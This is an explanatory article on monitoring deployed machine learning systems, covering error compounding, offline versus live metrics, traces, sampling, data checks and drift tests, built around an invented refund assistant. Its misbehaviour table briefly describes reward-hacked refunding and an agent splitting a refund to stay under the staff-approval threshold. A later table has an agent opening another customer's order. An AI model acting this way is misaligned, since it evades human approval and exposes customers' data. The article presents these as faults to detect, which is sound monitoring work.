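# Monitoring end-to-end machine learning systems after release, and the misbehaviour it reveals

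## Why a good test score does not show that a whole system works

In machine learning, engineers make software by fitting a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, to examples instead of writing the rules by hand. A firm rarely uses a model alone. The model is usually one part of an end-to-end system, which consists of all the parts that do a whole task, from incoming data to an action in the world. These parts include data feeds, models, the written instructions (prompts) that steer a language model, servers, tools and people. The pipeline is the ordered chain of parts that the data pass through. Monitoring means repeatedly measuring the system in use to check whether it still does what it should.

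Ordinary software needs monitoring, mostly for speed, errors and crashes, but machine learning systems need more. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and trade sources, describes systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their quality declines. A silent failure is a fault that produces wrong results without an error message or a crash. Engineers compute a test score before release, so it does not show failures that begin afterwards.

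### How engineers tune and test a model

Engineers usually split their examples into training, validation and test sets. They fit the model's adjustable numbers on the training set. They then use the validation set to choose settings that the fitting leaves open, such as the size of the model, by trying several and keeping the best. Because they chose the model by its validation score, that score slightly overstates its performance, so they score the finished model on the test set, which they have held back. O'Reilly's *Evaluating Machine Learning Models* distinguishes holding data back, which measures performance on "unseen" cases, from tuning the settings, which is a separate, higher-level process.

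Each test case has a label, which is its correct answer. Suppose a model gets 98% of 2,000 test cases right. The usual formula for sampling error then gives a range of about 97.4% to 98.6% for its accuracy on further cases drawn in the same way. A million test cases would narrow the range to a few hundredths of a percentage point. However many test cases there are, they cannot be used to check whether future cases will be drawn in the same way.

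### An invented example: the refund assistant

An imaginary online shop receives 1,000 refund claims a day and passes them to an assistant with five parts. An order feed collects what the customer bought, when, and at what price. A fraud model gives the claim a score between 0 and 1. A search step fetches the relevant passages of the shop's policy. A language model reads all this, decides whether to give a refund, and writes the reply. A payment tool pays any refund. Staff review the claims with the highest fraud scores.

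Suppose that each of the five parts is right 98% of the time and that the parts fail independently. The whole chain is right only when all five parts are, which has a probability of 0.98⁵, or about 90%. With 1,000 claims a day, each part on its own gets 20 wrong, but the system gets about 96 wrong.

Real parts do not fail independently. An order that went out in two parcels may cause errors in the order feed, the search step and the language model, so that failures are concentrated on the same few claims. If all the failures fell on the same 20 claims, the system would be right 98% of the time. A later part can also correct an earlier mistake, as when the language model detects that the policy passage is about shoes and searches again. A shared cause is much worse. If the order feed starts to deliver yesterday's records, every later part works from wrong facts, though each would still score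 98% on its own test set. Averages also hide when failures happen. A system that is right on nine claims in ten over a year may have failed on a tenth of the claims every day, or on every claim for 36 days, and the scores of its parts cannot show which.

### Four reasons why the score stops being informative

A model that did well on its test can fail later because the world changes, which engineers call drift. Suppose a shop uses a model to detect fraud, and in last year's data a stream of expensive claims meant fraud. The shop then begins to sell a phone with a bad battery, and honest customers send in many expensive claims. The model has not changed since its test, but it now flags these customers for fraud.

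The parts change as well, and a change to one part can upset the others. The best-known account is *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, in which the Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) warned that quick gains from machine learning bring heavy maintenance work. They called their principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its input signals, so if the values of one signal shift, the weight or usefulness of all the others may shift too. They wrote that the principle also applies to adding or removing a signal, and to changing the training settings, sampling methods or choice of data.

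Improving one model can make a whole system less accurate if its errors become more correlated with those of the other models, as Sculley and colleagues warned. Suppose the invented shop replaced its fraud model with three models that vote, each right 80% of the time and each failing independently. The majority is then right 89.6% of the time. Now the engineers improve the first model to 85%, but all its remaining mistakes fall on claims that the second model also gets wrong. The majority is now wrong on those 15% of claims, and on another 1% where the second and third models are both wrong, so its accuracy drops to 84%.

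They describe a related problem with decision thresholds that people set by hand. Suppose staff in the invented shop review every claim with a fraud score above 0.7, about 50 a day. A new fraud model ranks claims more accurately but gives lower scores throughout, so only 10 claims a day now score above 0.7. The model's test score has gone up, but staff review 40 fewer claims a day.

Recent trials of GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code edits inside a programmer's editor, show how much the parts surrounding a model matter. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) reports A/B tests, in which a firm assigns users at random to an old or a new version and compares the results. When the team changed only the model, developers dismissed 12.24% more suggestions than in the comparison group. When the team released the same model with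 four changes to the editor software, developers dismissed 10.06% fewer, though this fall was not statistically significant after the team corrected for the twelve measures it had checked. The measured effects on users went in opposite directions even though the model and its test scores were identical in the two trials.

A system also changes its own data. The invented shop learns whether a claim was honest only by investigating it, and it investigates only the claims its fraud model flags. Every fraud the model misses so enters next year's training set as an honest claim. Users can also be part of such a feedback loop. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that a new language model changes the prompts people send to it, so a comparison on a fixed set of prompts cannot by itself predict the result of an A/B test.

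The last reason, which would hold even if nothing ever changed, is that a test score is a proxy measure, something easy to count that stands in for the real goal. The shop can easily count how often its assistant agrees with the decisions staff made last year, but its goal is to pay the claims it owes, refuse the ones it does not, and keep its customers. Some of last year's decisions may have been wrong, and a correct refusal can still lose a customer if its tone is insulting.

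### How well test scores predict live results

The travel site Booking.com measured whether a better score brings a better result in use. In *150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez (2019) drew on about 150 models that the company had put into use. For some of them, they compared the change in the offline score, computed on stored data, with the change in a business result, such as the share of visitors who book. They measured the business result in randomised trials with live users.

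Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article on the study, reports a correlation of −0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, between offline gain and business gain across 23 classifiers and rankers. The offline score for classifiers was ROC AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. For rankers it was mean reciprocal rank, the average of one divided by the position of the first right item. The article also mentions 46 paired comparisons, which does not match the 23. It probably means 23 comparisons of an old model with a new one, or 46 models in all.

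The correlation is close to zero, but it is based on only 23 points. A standard approximation puts the 90% range for the underlying correlation at roughly −0.44 to 0.26, so the data rule out a strong positive link but not a weak one. The changes tested were also refinements to models in regular use, which may already have provided most of the benefit, so the result does not mean that a useless model would have done as well as a good one.

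A blog summary of the Booking.com paper *150 successful machine learning models* (2019) lists four reasons why a better test score may not bring more business value. There may be no more value to extract. The old and new models may agree on nearly every user, leaving few people for whom the change could make a difference. Predictions that are too accurate can unsettle customers. A model can also become too good at a proxy measure. Data Science Central quotes the example of a model that learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one on the screen. Users clicked, presumably to compare them, then had too many near-identical choices and booked less. Speed, which accuracy scores do not measure, also mattered. In another Booking.com experiment, a delay about 30% longer reduced conversion by about 0.5%.

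Later tests of the same question disagree. In *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied 36 offline measures for product search at Amazon and found that they agreed with live results on which of two ranking models was better up to 97% of the time. In *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, Wilm and Normann (2025) ran a live experiment at the German retailer OTTO and found significant agreement between some offline measures and clicks, purchases after a click, and units sold. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.95 over ten versions of a chat model, but the offline score came from a model built to predict "love" reactions, and the live result was the number of love reactions. It also cautions that slow outcomes, such as whether users stay with the product,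 are much harder to predict.

The Copilot team found much less. It compared five offline benchmarks with full A/B tests of 20 candidate versions, and none of the associations it reported between benchmark and live results was significant after correction. Most of the correlations rested on eight to ten experiments, so only a very strong link could have reached significance. Still, in both phases of the project, versions with a higher total score on the benchmark of simulated editing sessions tended to have more suggestions dismissed (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.60) but hardly more accepted (0.25 and 0.05). Gong and colleagues consider this consistent with the benchmark partly measuring how often a model makes suggestions.

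The largest of these tests comes from Meta. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) covers 489 comparisons from 27 live experiments on a chat assistant. The raw offline score came from a classifier that estimates whether a user will return within six hours. Of 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, 68 showed a clear live effect. The raw score gave firm predictions for 72 of the 113; 24 were right and 31 pointed the wrong way. The team then combined the score with three other facts known before each experiment, using weights fitted to earlier live results. This combination gave 75 firm predictions; 58 were right and none pointed the wrong way.

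Most of the correction came from accounting for whether the new model belonged to a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. When the tiers differed, the raw score nearly always predicted the opposite of the live result. When they matched, the combination's small advantage could have been chance. An offline score can therefore predict live results, but the Meta engineers needed live experiments to discover that theirs was inverted and to learn how to interpret it. The live result they were predicting was engagement, which is itself a proxy for whether the assistant helped anyone.

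### Whether a better test set would be enough

Better tests could solve part of this problem by using newer cases, whole conversations and a score closer to the real aim. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) shows that a language model may answer the same question differently in a bare test and in a user's logged-in session, and proposes that testers simulate the user's history. In an exploratory study, Li and colleagues found that 250 well-chosen conversations, each continued for three simulated turns, predicted live results slightly better than 5,000 cases scored once.

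For the invented shop, a test that runs claims through all five parts would catch most of the problems caused by changing parts, if the shop ran it before every change. It would miss changes that the shop does not make itself, such as an unannounced update by the language model's supplier. A better measure would narrow the gap between proxy and goal but not close it. Newer test cases would reflect changes in the world only up to the day they were collected.

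A test run before release captures almost none of the system's effect on its own data, because customers have not yet written any claims in response to the new assistant. *When Both Sides Adapt* derives a condition under which a fixed test still ranks two models correctly, and a firm can estimate that condition from past data. If the firm does not believe the condition holds, the paper recommends running the live experiment.

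The shop could collect fresh claims every week, label them and run the test again, but it would then be measuring the system repeatedly in use, which is monitoring. Monitoring and testing before release catch different problems. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) assigns known failures to offline tests before release, and new failures and shifts in the data to measurement on the live service.

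### The kinds of misbehaviour to look for

Misbehaviour here means any departure from what the system is meant to do, intended or not, whether the cause is a broken part, a changed world or something the model learned. Six kinds of misbehaviour need different checks, although several may first appear in the same way, such as a rise in the number of refunds. The last kind concerns agents, which are models that pursue a task over many steps by calling tools. An agent's final answer is poor evidence that it behaved properly because, as Naveed and colleagues note, it can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action.

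| Kind | What happens | In the invented refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inputs | A feed delivers missing, stale or garbled data | The order feed sends prices in cents, and a $40 kettle becomes a $4,000 one |
| Drift | The incoming data, or their relation to the right answer, change over time | Honest claims for a defective phone look like last year's fraud |
| Feedback loops | The system's outputs change the data on which engineers later train or judge it | Frauds that the model missed enter the next training set as honest claims |
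| Regressions | A change to the system lowers its quality | After an update the language model ignores the 30-day limit on returns |
| Wrongly rewarded behaviour | Training rewarded something other than the real goal | Training on customer ratings produced a model that refunds nearly everyone |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | An agent takes a step that nobody permitted | The assistant splits one large refund into three, each below the sum that needs staff approval |

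## Deciding what the system must do and what to record

To monitor its refund assistant, the invented shop first has to define what the assistant should do in terms that staff can count. An outcome measure counts how often the whole system reaches its goal. The shop could use the share of claims that the assistant settles correctly, meaning that it pays what the policy requires and refuses everything else.

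People in the same firm may still disagree about what counts as correct. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that data scientists often judged predictions by whether they matched the true rate in the population, while business staff judged them by whether the system acted as often as the firm wanted. On a day with 80 suspicious claims, the shop's data scientist would want the fraud model to flag 80, but the head of the review team, whose staff can review only 50, might call that a fault. The shop has to settle these disagreements, and odd cases such as a goodwill refund on day 31, before it can count the system's errors.

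An outcome measure can look good while the system does harm. Suppose the shop owes a refund on 900 of its 1,000 daily claims. An assistant that paid every claim would be right 90% of the time, about as often as the five-part chain with its 96 errors a day. But it would wrongly pay 100 claims a day, which is $6,000 at $60 a claim. If half of the chain's errors are wrong payments, the chain would wrongly pay 48 claims, or $2,880. The shop therefore needs guardrail measures too, which must not get worse while it tries to improve the outcome. These should include both money wrongly paid and complaints, because an assistant could cut wrong payments to zero by refusing every claim.

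Each part also needs its own measure so that the shop can tell where claims are going wrong. Every night, it can compare a few hundred records from the order feed with its sales ledger. For the fraud model, it can count how many flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. Naveed and colleagues point out that a poor answer may come from a missing passage, an irrelevant one, or a model that misused a good one, so the search step and the language model need separate measures. For the payment tool, the shop can check that each payment equals the amount the language model approved.

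### Setting limits before the data arrive

Each measure needs a baseline and a limit at which somebody must act. Naveed and colleagues note that the same figure can lead to different conclusions under different baselines and limits. Suppose the assistant approves 93% of claims this week, one point more than last week and six points more than in the same week last year. An engineer who wants to keep the new model can choose last week as the baseline and report that little has changed.

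Chance variation makes it more tempting to set limits after seeing the results. If the shop tracks twelve independent measures, and each strays outside its normal range one week in twenty, at least one will stray in 46% of weeks. A team that hasn't set its limits in advance can dismiss a real warning as chance, or pick the one measure that improved and call the change a success.

The shop can use old data to set limits for new data. If wrong payments average 48 a day and occur independently, the daily count will typically be within about 7 of that average. A limit of 50 would raise an alarm on about one normal day in three, while a limit of 70 would hardly ever do so. The shop can change a limit later if it writes down why and applies the new one only to future weeks. One team in the study by Leest and colleagues knew that its model should give a positive prediction in about 5% of cases,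 so it could treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with the model or the population.

### The trace of a single claim

Measures show that something has changed, but to find out why, engineers need to see what happened to particular claims. A trace records everything the system did to handle one request. *Traccia* (2026), a paper on a platform for overseeing AI systems, describes a trace as a graph of "spans", each recording one step. The links run from each step to the steps it started and never form a loop. If the language model searches the policy a second time, that search appears as a span under the language model's span.

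Here is an invented trace for a customer whose kettle arrived broken. The version stamps identify which model, prompt, settings, servers and data the assistant used.

| Step | What happened | Time | Version stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order feed | Found one kettle, $40, delivered 12 days ago | 0.1 s | Order data from 06:00 today |
| Fraud model | Gave a score of 0.12, so no staff review | 0.1 s | Fraud model 7; settings file 12 (review above 0.7) |
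| Search step | Fetched the passages on damaged goods and the 30-day limit | 0.3 s | Policy text of 1 September |
| Language model | Approved $40 and wrote the reply | 2.1 s | Model requested and model that answered; prompt 23; temperature 0; server group B |
| Payment tool | Paid $40 to the customer's card | 0.6 s | Payment tool 5 |

The model stamp shows whether wrong decisions began with a new model. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a standard format for such records from the open-source project OpenTelemetry, has one field for the model that the customer's software requested and another for the model that answered. A shop may request a model by a general name and get whichever dated version the supplier currently runs under that name. If it records both names, it can notice an unannounced update.

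The prompt stamp shows which wording of the instructions the model had. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list of fields includes the prompt's name and the agent's version but not the prompt's version, so the shop would have to add that. It could use a short code computed from the prompt's text, so that the code changes whenever anyone edits a word.

The settings stamp lets engineers run the claim again under the same conditions. The settings include the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the maximum reply length. Some services also accept a seed, a number that makes the same answer more likely on a second run but does not guarantee it. The stamp should also include the shop's decision thresholds, such as the fraud score above which staff review a claim.

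Suppose wrong decisions rise from 96 a day to 116. Sorting the claims by server stamp shows whether the errors come from particular machines. There might be 30 errors among the 100 claims that group B handled and 86 among the other 900. Group B is then wrong 30% of the time, while the rest of the system is no worse than before. A shop that rents its language model may see only the supplier's public address, and then only the supplier can make this comparison.

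The data stamp shows whether a decision was bad in itself or was sound but based on old facts. *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (Shankar and Parameswaran, 2021) describes a mobile app with about 20 prediction tasks, with some details changed for confidentiality. The process that refreshed the app's user data had not run successfully for weeks, so the models kept using old values and did badly for new users. The firm noticed only when a model's accuracy dropped, though a date on the user data would have shown the fault on the first day.

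### Five layers, and a fault visible only in each

The trace above follows the refund assistant's own steps, but some faults lie in the machines it runs on or in what customers see. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers. The faults in the table are invented, and each could occur while the measures in the other four layers all look normal.

| Layer | What it contains | A fault visible only there |
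|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Collecting, checking, joining and converting data | The feed fills in missing delivery dates with order dates, and the model correctly applies the 30-day limit to the wrong date |
| Inference | The path from prepared input to model output | The language model has the right policy passage and misreads it |
| Agentic | Planning, memory and the use of tools over several steps | The assistant opens another customer's order on its way to a correct refund |
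| Serving infrastructure | Computers, networks and storage | Memory on the chips is nearly full every noon, though no request has failed yet |
| Application and business | The setting in which people use the output | The shop's web page cuts off long replies, so customers never read how to return the goods |

The serving layer needs its own monitoring. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) points out that engineers who measure only the ordinary processors cannot see bottlenecks on accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models.

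A symptom can also appear in one layer when the cause is in another. A practitioner told Leest and colleagues about an alarm set off by a sharp drop in throughput, the number of predictions a model makes in a given time. The drop looked like a server problem, but the cause was a model input arriving empty from a system further up the pipeline. The team needed measures in both layers to explain the alarm and to see that the empty input mattered.

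None of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. Inference gets the most attention and serving infrastructure the least. The sources include many product websites, so the counts reflect what researchers and vendors write about, which may differ from what firms have built.

### What teams record in practice

Leest and colleagues held seven focus groups with 37 participants at six organisations in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and online retail. Participants placed their own system on a printed diagram, then described how real incidents surfaced and how they found the causes. The researchers counted how many groups mentioned each kind of record.

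| What the team recorded | Groups |
|---|---|
| Predictions, such as the share of cases flagged | 6 |
| Inputs as the model received them, such as the share of missing values | 5 |
| Actions taken on the predictions | 4 |
| Outcomes, such as the share of visitors who buy | 4 |
| Quality of the stored data prepared for the model | 3 |
| Speed and load of the model in service | 3 |
| Customer groups, such as country or type of device | 3 |
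| Quality of the raw source data, such as row counts | 2 |
| Maps of how data flow through the pipeline | 2 |
| Written rules for plausible inputs or predictions | 2 |
| A description of the model | 1 |
| Version of the decision settings | 1 |

A low count does not prove that teams lack the record. The researchers asked open questions instead of going through a checklist, so participants may not have mentioned every record they keep. The researchers also relied on these accounts without inspecting dashboards or incident tickets. Version stamps are probably more common than the table's count. The survey *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) cites an analysis of 110 open-source machine learning applications, which found that the most important information developers logged was about managing data, models and configurations.

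Most teams in the focus groups versioned their code, settings and data formats, but they had no link between the versions and the alerts. One participant explained that the team tracked its configurations, but nothing automatically matched a configuration change with the sharp shift in the figures that followed, so somebody had to think of looking. The shop should therefore put its version stamps in the trace itself, where it can sort claims by version as easily as by date.

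Four of the seven groups struggled to collect outcomes. One had no place in its product to ask customers for feedback, and others got the outcomes too late. Some teams could not learn what would have happened without the model, because regulation or business risk prevented them from leaving some cases untreated. Two groups did learn this, by making predictions for a small share of cases and not acting on them.

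Four groups also wanted checks at the points where one team hands data to another. Five had no map of what depends on what, and in one of these, a changed setting at the start of the pipeline led to "a pretty busy two weeks" of searching for the cause. A team that had such a map used it to find which filter was discarding its data. Five groups relied mainly on colleagues' unwritten knowledge of what counts as a correct result, and learned of faults when somebody complained. Participants also had no systematic record of outside events, such as sales campaigns and supply problems, that could explain a harmless shift.

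### How many claims to examine

The shop can record every claim but cannot have staff read them all. At five minutes each, reading 1,000 claims would take 83 hours a day, while reading 50 would take about four. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends automatically scoring a sample of live outputs, and notes that few organisations can reliably assess the quality of live outputs beyond error rates and speed.

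The size of the sample determines which faults it is likely to contain. If a fault affects a share p of claims independently, the chance that n claims include no example is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one example, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the sample needs about 3/p claims. That is about 300 claims for a fault that affects 1% of them, and about 30,000 for one that affects 0.01%.

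A person who reads 50 claims a day needs six days to read 300 and 600 days to read 30,000. An automatic check on every claim covers 30,000 in 30 days, during which the rarer fault occurs about three times. By the same rule, if 300 random claims contain no example of a fault, its true rate is probably below 1%, though it need not be zero.

The rule holds only if the reader recognises every bad case. A reader who spots only half of them must read twice as many claims. The sample must also cover the whole period. Suppose a fault spoils 300 claims on one day and none during the rest of the month, which is 1% of the month's 30,000 claims. The shop has about a 97% chance of catching the fault if it reads ten random claims every day, but no chance if it reads 300 claims from some other day.

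The shop can find more faults with the same effort by choosing claims that are likely to have gone wrong, but then it has to correct its estimate of the error rate. Say it reads all 20 claims that led to a complaint and a random 49 of the other 980. It finds 15 errors in the first group and 4 in the 49. The raw error rate is 19 out of 69, or 28%. But each of the 49 represents 20 of the 980, so the better estimate is 15 + 4 × 20 = 95 errors in 1,000, or 9.5%.

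A program that chooses whether to keep the record of a step when the step starts can use only the information available then, which in OpenTelemetry's format includes the model requested and the server's address. Complaints arrive after the assistant has finished, so to keep the traces of claims that went wrong, the shop has to store every trace for a while and choose later.

### Storage, privacy and what to give up

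Storage is cheap for the shop, because a year of claims fits in 15 gigabytes if a full trace takes 40 kilobytes. A service with 100 million requests a day would produce 4 terabytes daily with traces of the same size. Even a small firm can end up with too much data if it saves the inputs and outputs of every part of a data-heavy pipeline. Shankar once worked at a start-up that had to purge its logs every few months. Shankar and Parameswaran suggest keeping random samples, or histograms, which count how many values fall into each range. A histogram can show that refunds have become larger, but it can't identify which customer got the wrong refund.

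Privacy is the harder limit for a refund assistant, because customers write about their addresses, illnesses and bank accounts. OpenTelemetry leaves the text of messages out of its records unless the user opts in, and warns that it is likely to contain personal data. An earlier version of the standard, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations*, required any tool that captures prompts and replies to let users turn this off, and gave privacy as the first reason. But engineers may need the text to understand a fault, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025 when privacy controls limited their access to users' conversations.

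The shop has three main options between recording everything and recording no text, and it can combine them. It can keep the text of only a sample of claims, but it may then miss rare faults. It can redact the text by replacing names and card numbers with codes. If each customer always gets the same code, staff can still see that one person filed nine claims. But redaction programs miss some personal details, and they can remove the evidence of a fault such as addressing a customer by somebody else's name. The shop can also delete the text after a short time, which protects customers from later leaks but makes it harder to investigate faults that appear slowly.

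Version stamps, times and amounts take up little space and reveal much less about a customer than the messages do, so the shop could keep them for every claim for two years. It could keep redacted text for 30 days, and the text of 50 random claims a day for a year. If a bank disputes a payment after 60 days, the shop can still tell which model, prompt and policy text the assistant used, but it will probably have deleted what the customer wrote.

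## Checking incoming data for faults and drift

The refund assistant can go wrong before any of its models has run, because every later part relies on data from the order feed. Checks on incoming data also need no labels, so the shop can run them as soon as the data arrive, whereas it may wait weeks to learn whether a claim was honest.

An alarm from such a check may mean that a part has broken and the values are wrong, or that the values are right and the world has changed. Engineers need to know which, because a model retrained on faulty data learns the fault, and "repairing" correct data hides a real change.

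### Checks on form, range, gaps and age

A schema specifies the names of the fields in each record, the type of each value, and which fields may be empty. A program can check each incoming record against the schema. It can also check whether each value falls within a plausible range, count the missing values, and check how old the newest record is.

Suppose the invented shop's order feed switches overnight from dollars to cents, so the refund assistant reads the price of a $40 kettle as $4,000.

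| Check | The shop's rule | Result after the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The price is a number above zero | Passes |
| Missing values | At most 1% of prices are empty | Passes |
| Freshness | The newest order is less than 24 hours old | Passes |
| Range of each record | The price is at most $2,000 | Flags every item that really costs more than $20 |
| Range of the day's median | The median price is between $30 and $60 | Flags the whole batch, which has a median of 4,000 |

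With only the first three checks, the assistant could approve a day's 900 valid claims at 100 times their value and pay $5.4 million instead of $54,000.

The check on the median works only if the fault is widespread. If one supplier with 3% of the orders switches to cents, the median hardly moves. The check on each record still catches that supplier's items above $20 but misses the cheaper ones. The shop needs its nightly comparison with the sales ledger to find the cheaper items, because a random sample of 300 records would include about nine from that supplier.

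Engineers can write these rules by hand or derive them from past data. Naveed and colleagues cite Google's TensorFlow Data Validation as a mature tool that learns a schema, computes statistics and detects anomalies. Somebody should read a learned schema before using it, because a tool that learns from a week of faulty data will treat the fault as normal. In *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2019), Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues at Google argued that errors in the input data can cancel out any gain from a faster or more accurate algorithm, and that firms should treat the data as a production asset as important as the algorithm.

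The shop also has to decide what to do when a check fails. If the median is wildly wrong, it can hold back the batch and use yesterday's prices, most of which will still be correct. If a single claim is bad, it should send that claim to staff, because stopping the feed would delay hundreds of good ones. The choice is harder when engineers retrain a model on every new batch, because a lax check lets faulty data into training, while a check that blocks too many batches leaves the model out of date.

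### Training-serving skew

Data sometimes pass every check but are still wrong for the model. One example is training-serving skew, a difference that the pipeline creates between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It often arises because separate programs prepare the training data and the live data.

Suppose the shop's fraud model uses the number of refunds each customer has had. The training program counts refunds over the past 365 days, but the live program, which another team wrote, counts only the past 30 days to save time. A customer with nine refunds in the past year, one of them in the past 30 days, has a count of 9 in the training data and 1 in the live data. Both counts are plausible, so the schema and range checks pass, but the model treats a frequent claimant as an occasional one.

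The most direct test is to store the values that the live model received and compare them with the values the training program computes for the same claims. Because the customers are the same, any difference comes from the pipeline, provided the training program counts only refunds made before each claim arrived. Comparing averages is easier but less conclusive, because a lower average in the live data could also mean that customers are claiming less often.

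By 2017, engineers at the Google Play app store had found a case of skew by comparing one day's training data with the same day's records from the live service. A few features, the input values that a model uses, were always present in the training data but missing from the live records. In a randomised trial with live users, removing the skew raised the rate of app installs from the store's main page by 2%. Firms have little reason to publish repairs that changed nothing, so a 2% gain is probably not typical. Still, the case shows that a working, profitable system can contain this kind of fault without anyone noticing.

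### A decade of outages at Google

Ordinary software faults cause many of the failures in machine learning systems. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous machine learning pipelines. They classified each outage by whether it was specific to machine learning and by whether it came from the system being distributed across many computers. Most of the outages were not specific to machine learning and had more to do with the distributed design.

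The lecture notes *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), written for a Stanford course, report that 60 of the 96 outages (62.5%) had causes not directly related to machine learning. Typical causes included a scheduler that made a mistake and a step that joined data from several sources incorrectly. Another Google engineer, McGlohon (2021), in *Demystifying ML in Production*, described 30% of the outages in the same review as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". The remaining 36 outages in the lecture notes would be 37.5%, so the two accounts probably classify some outages differently, but in both only about a third were specific to machine learning.

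That share is based only on outages that somebody noticed in one pipeline at one company. A model that gradually gets worse may never lead to an incident report, so the review could understate the share of failures specific to machine learning. According to the lecture notes, that share was also likely to rise as firms' tools and practices matured.

Given the outage record, the shop should also rule out a fault before it concludes from a drift alarm that its customers have changed. According to *data distribution shifts and monitoring*, a large percentage of apparent shifts on monitoring dashboards come from internal errors, such as filling in missing values wrongly or using the wrong version of a model.

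### What can change when data drift

Drift is a change in P(X), P(Y) or P(Y|X), where X is the input and Y is the right answer. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(Y) is how often each answer is right, and P(Y|X) is how often each answer is right for a given kind of input.

In the invented shop, X is whether a claim is for more than $100, and Y is whether the shop should refuse it. The table shows 1,000 claims a day in three situations.

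| Situation | Claims over $100 | Of these, to refuse | Other claims | Of these, to refuse | All claims to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 40 (5%) | 100 |
| More expensive claims | 400 | 120 (30%) | 600 | 30 (5%) | 150 |
| Fraudsters move to cheap goods | 200 | 10 (5%) | 800 | 90 (11.25%) | 100 |

When the share of expensive claims rises, P(X) changes, and P(Y) rises from 10% to 15% as a result. P(Y|X) stays the same, so what the fraud model learned about expensive claims is still true. When fraudsters move to cheap goods, P(Y|X) changes but P(X) and P(Y) do not. P(Y) is the average of P(Y|X) over all the inputs, so it can change only if P(X) or P(Y|X) does.

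*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes two simple kinds of shift. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Label shift changes P(Y) but not P(X|Y), the typical inputs for each answer. The paper points out that real changes are often more complicated. A flu season changes how many patients have flu, while a mutation or a partly effective vaccine changes the symptoms of those who have it. A change in P(Y|X) is usually called concept drift. The Stanford lecture notes give the example of a web search for "Wuhan", which in 2019 probably meant that somebody wanted travel information and a year later usually concerned COVID-19.

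Firms often don't have the correct answers when they need to check a model's predictions. They therefore use changes in the model's inputs and predictions as proxies for its performance, as Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) note in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*.

### Measuring a change in the inputs

The population stability index summarises how far the shares of several groups have moved. For each group, an engineer subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. The index is the sum over all groups:

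PSI = Σ (new − old) × ln(new / old)

Suppose the shop sorts its claims into three groups by value, and the groups' shares change from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 30% and 30%.

| Value of claim | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $40 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| $40 to $100 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over $100 | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

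Engineers usually treat an index below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so the index of 0.063 would count as little change. But these limits don't account for the consequences of a shift. If 30% of claims over $100 and 5% of the others are still bad, the shop now receives 125 bad claims a day instead of 100.

They are also the same for every sample size. If the shop divides only 100 claims into ten groups, the index will exceed 0.1 more than a third of the time even when nothing has changed.

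The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares numbers without grouping them. For every amount, it compares the share of old claims below that amount with the share of new claims below it, and takes the largest gap. In the example, 50% of the old claims and 40% of the new ones are under $40, so the largest gap is at least 10 percentage points. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new claims, chance alone produces a gap above 6.1 points only about 5% of the time. The test therefore raises an alarm about the same data that the stability index scores as little changed, because the index measures the size of a change while the test measures how unlikely such a change would be by chance alone.

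Both methods check one feature at a time, so they can miss a change in how features are related. Suppose half of the shop's claims come from new customers and half are for phones, both last year and this year. Last year new customers claimed for phones as often as other customers, but this year they make nearly all the phone claims. Neither feature's distribution has changed, but the new combination may be a sign of organised fraud.

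A classifier can detect such a change. Engineers label last year's claims "old" and this year's "new", train a model to tell them apart, and test it on claims held back from training. If the two sets are alike, the model does no better than guessing. On 1,000 test claims, half of them old, guessing would usually get between 47% and 53% right. If the model gets 70% right, the data have changed, and the engineers can look at which features it used. Before training, they must remove any feature that merely tracks the date. Order numbers, for example, rise over time, so a classifier that uses them can separate old from new almost perfectly without finding any change that matters.

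### Why drift alarms mislead

Suppose a model has 200 features and engineers test each one for drift every day at the 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, an average of 200 × 0.05 = 10 features will set off an alarm each day. That is 3,650 false alarms a year, and people who get that many soon stop reading them.

Engineers can make each test stricter by dividing the 5% by 200 and testing each feature at the 0.025% level. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, which still allows false alarms on about 18 days a year. However, stricter tests miss more real changes. With 1,000 old and 1,000 new claims, the gap in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test has to reach 9.5 percentage points to trigger an alarm, instead of 6.1.

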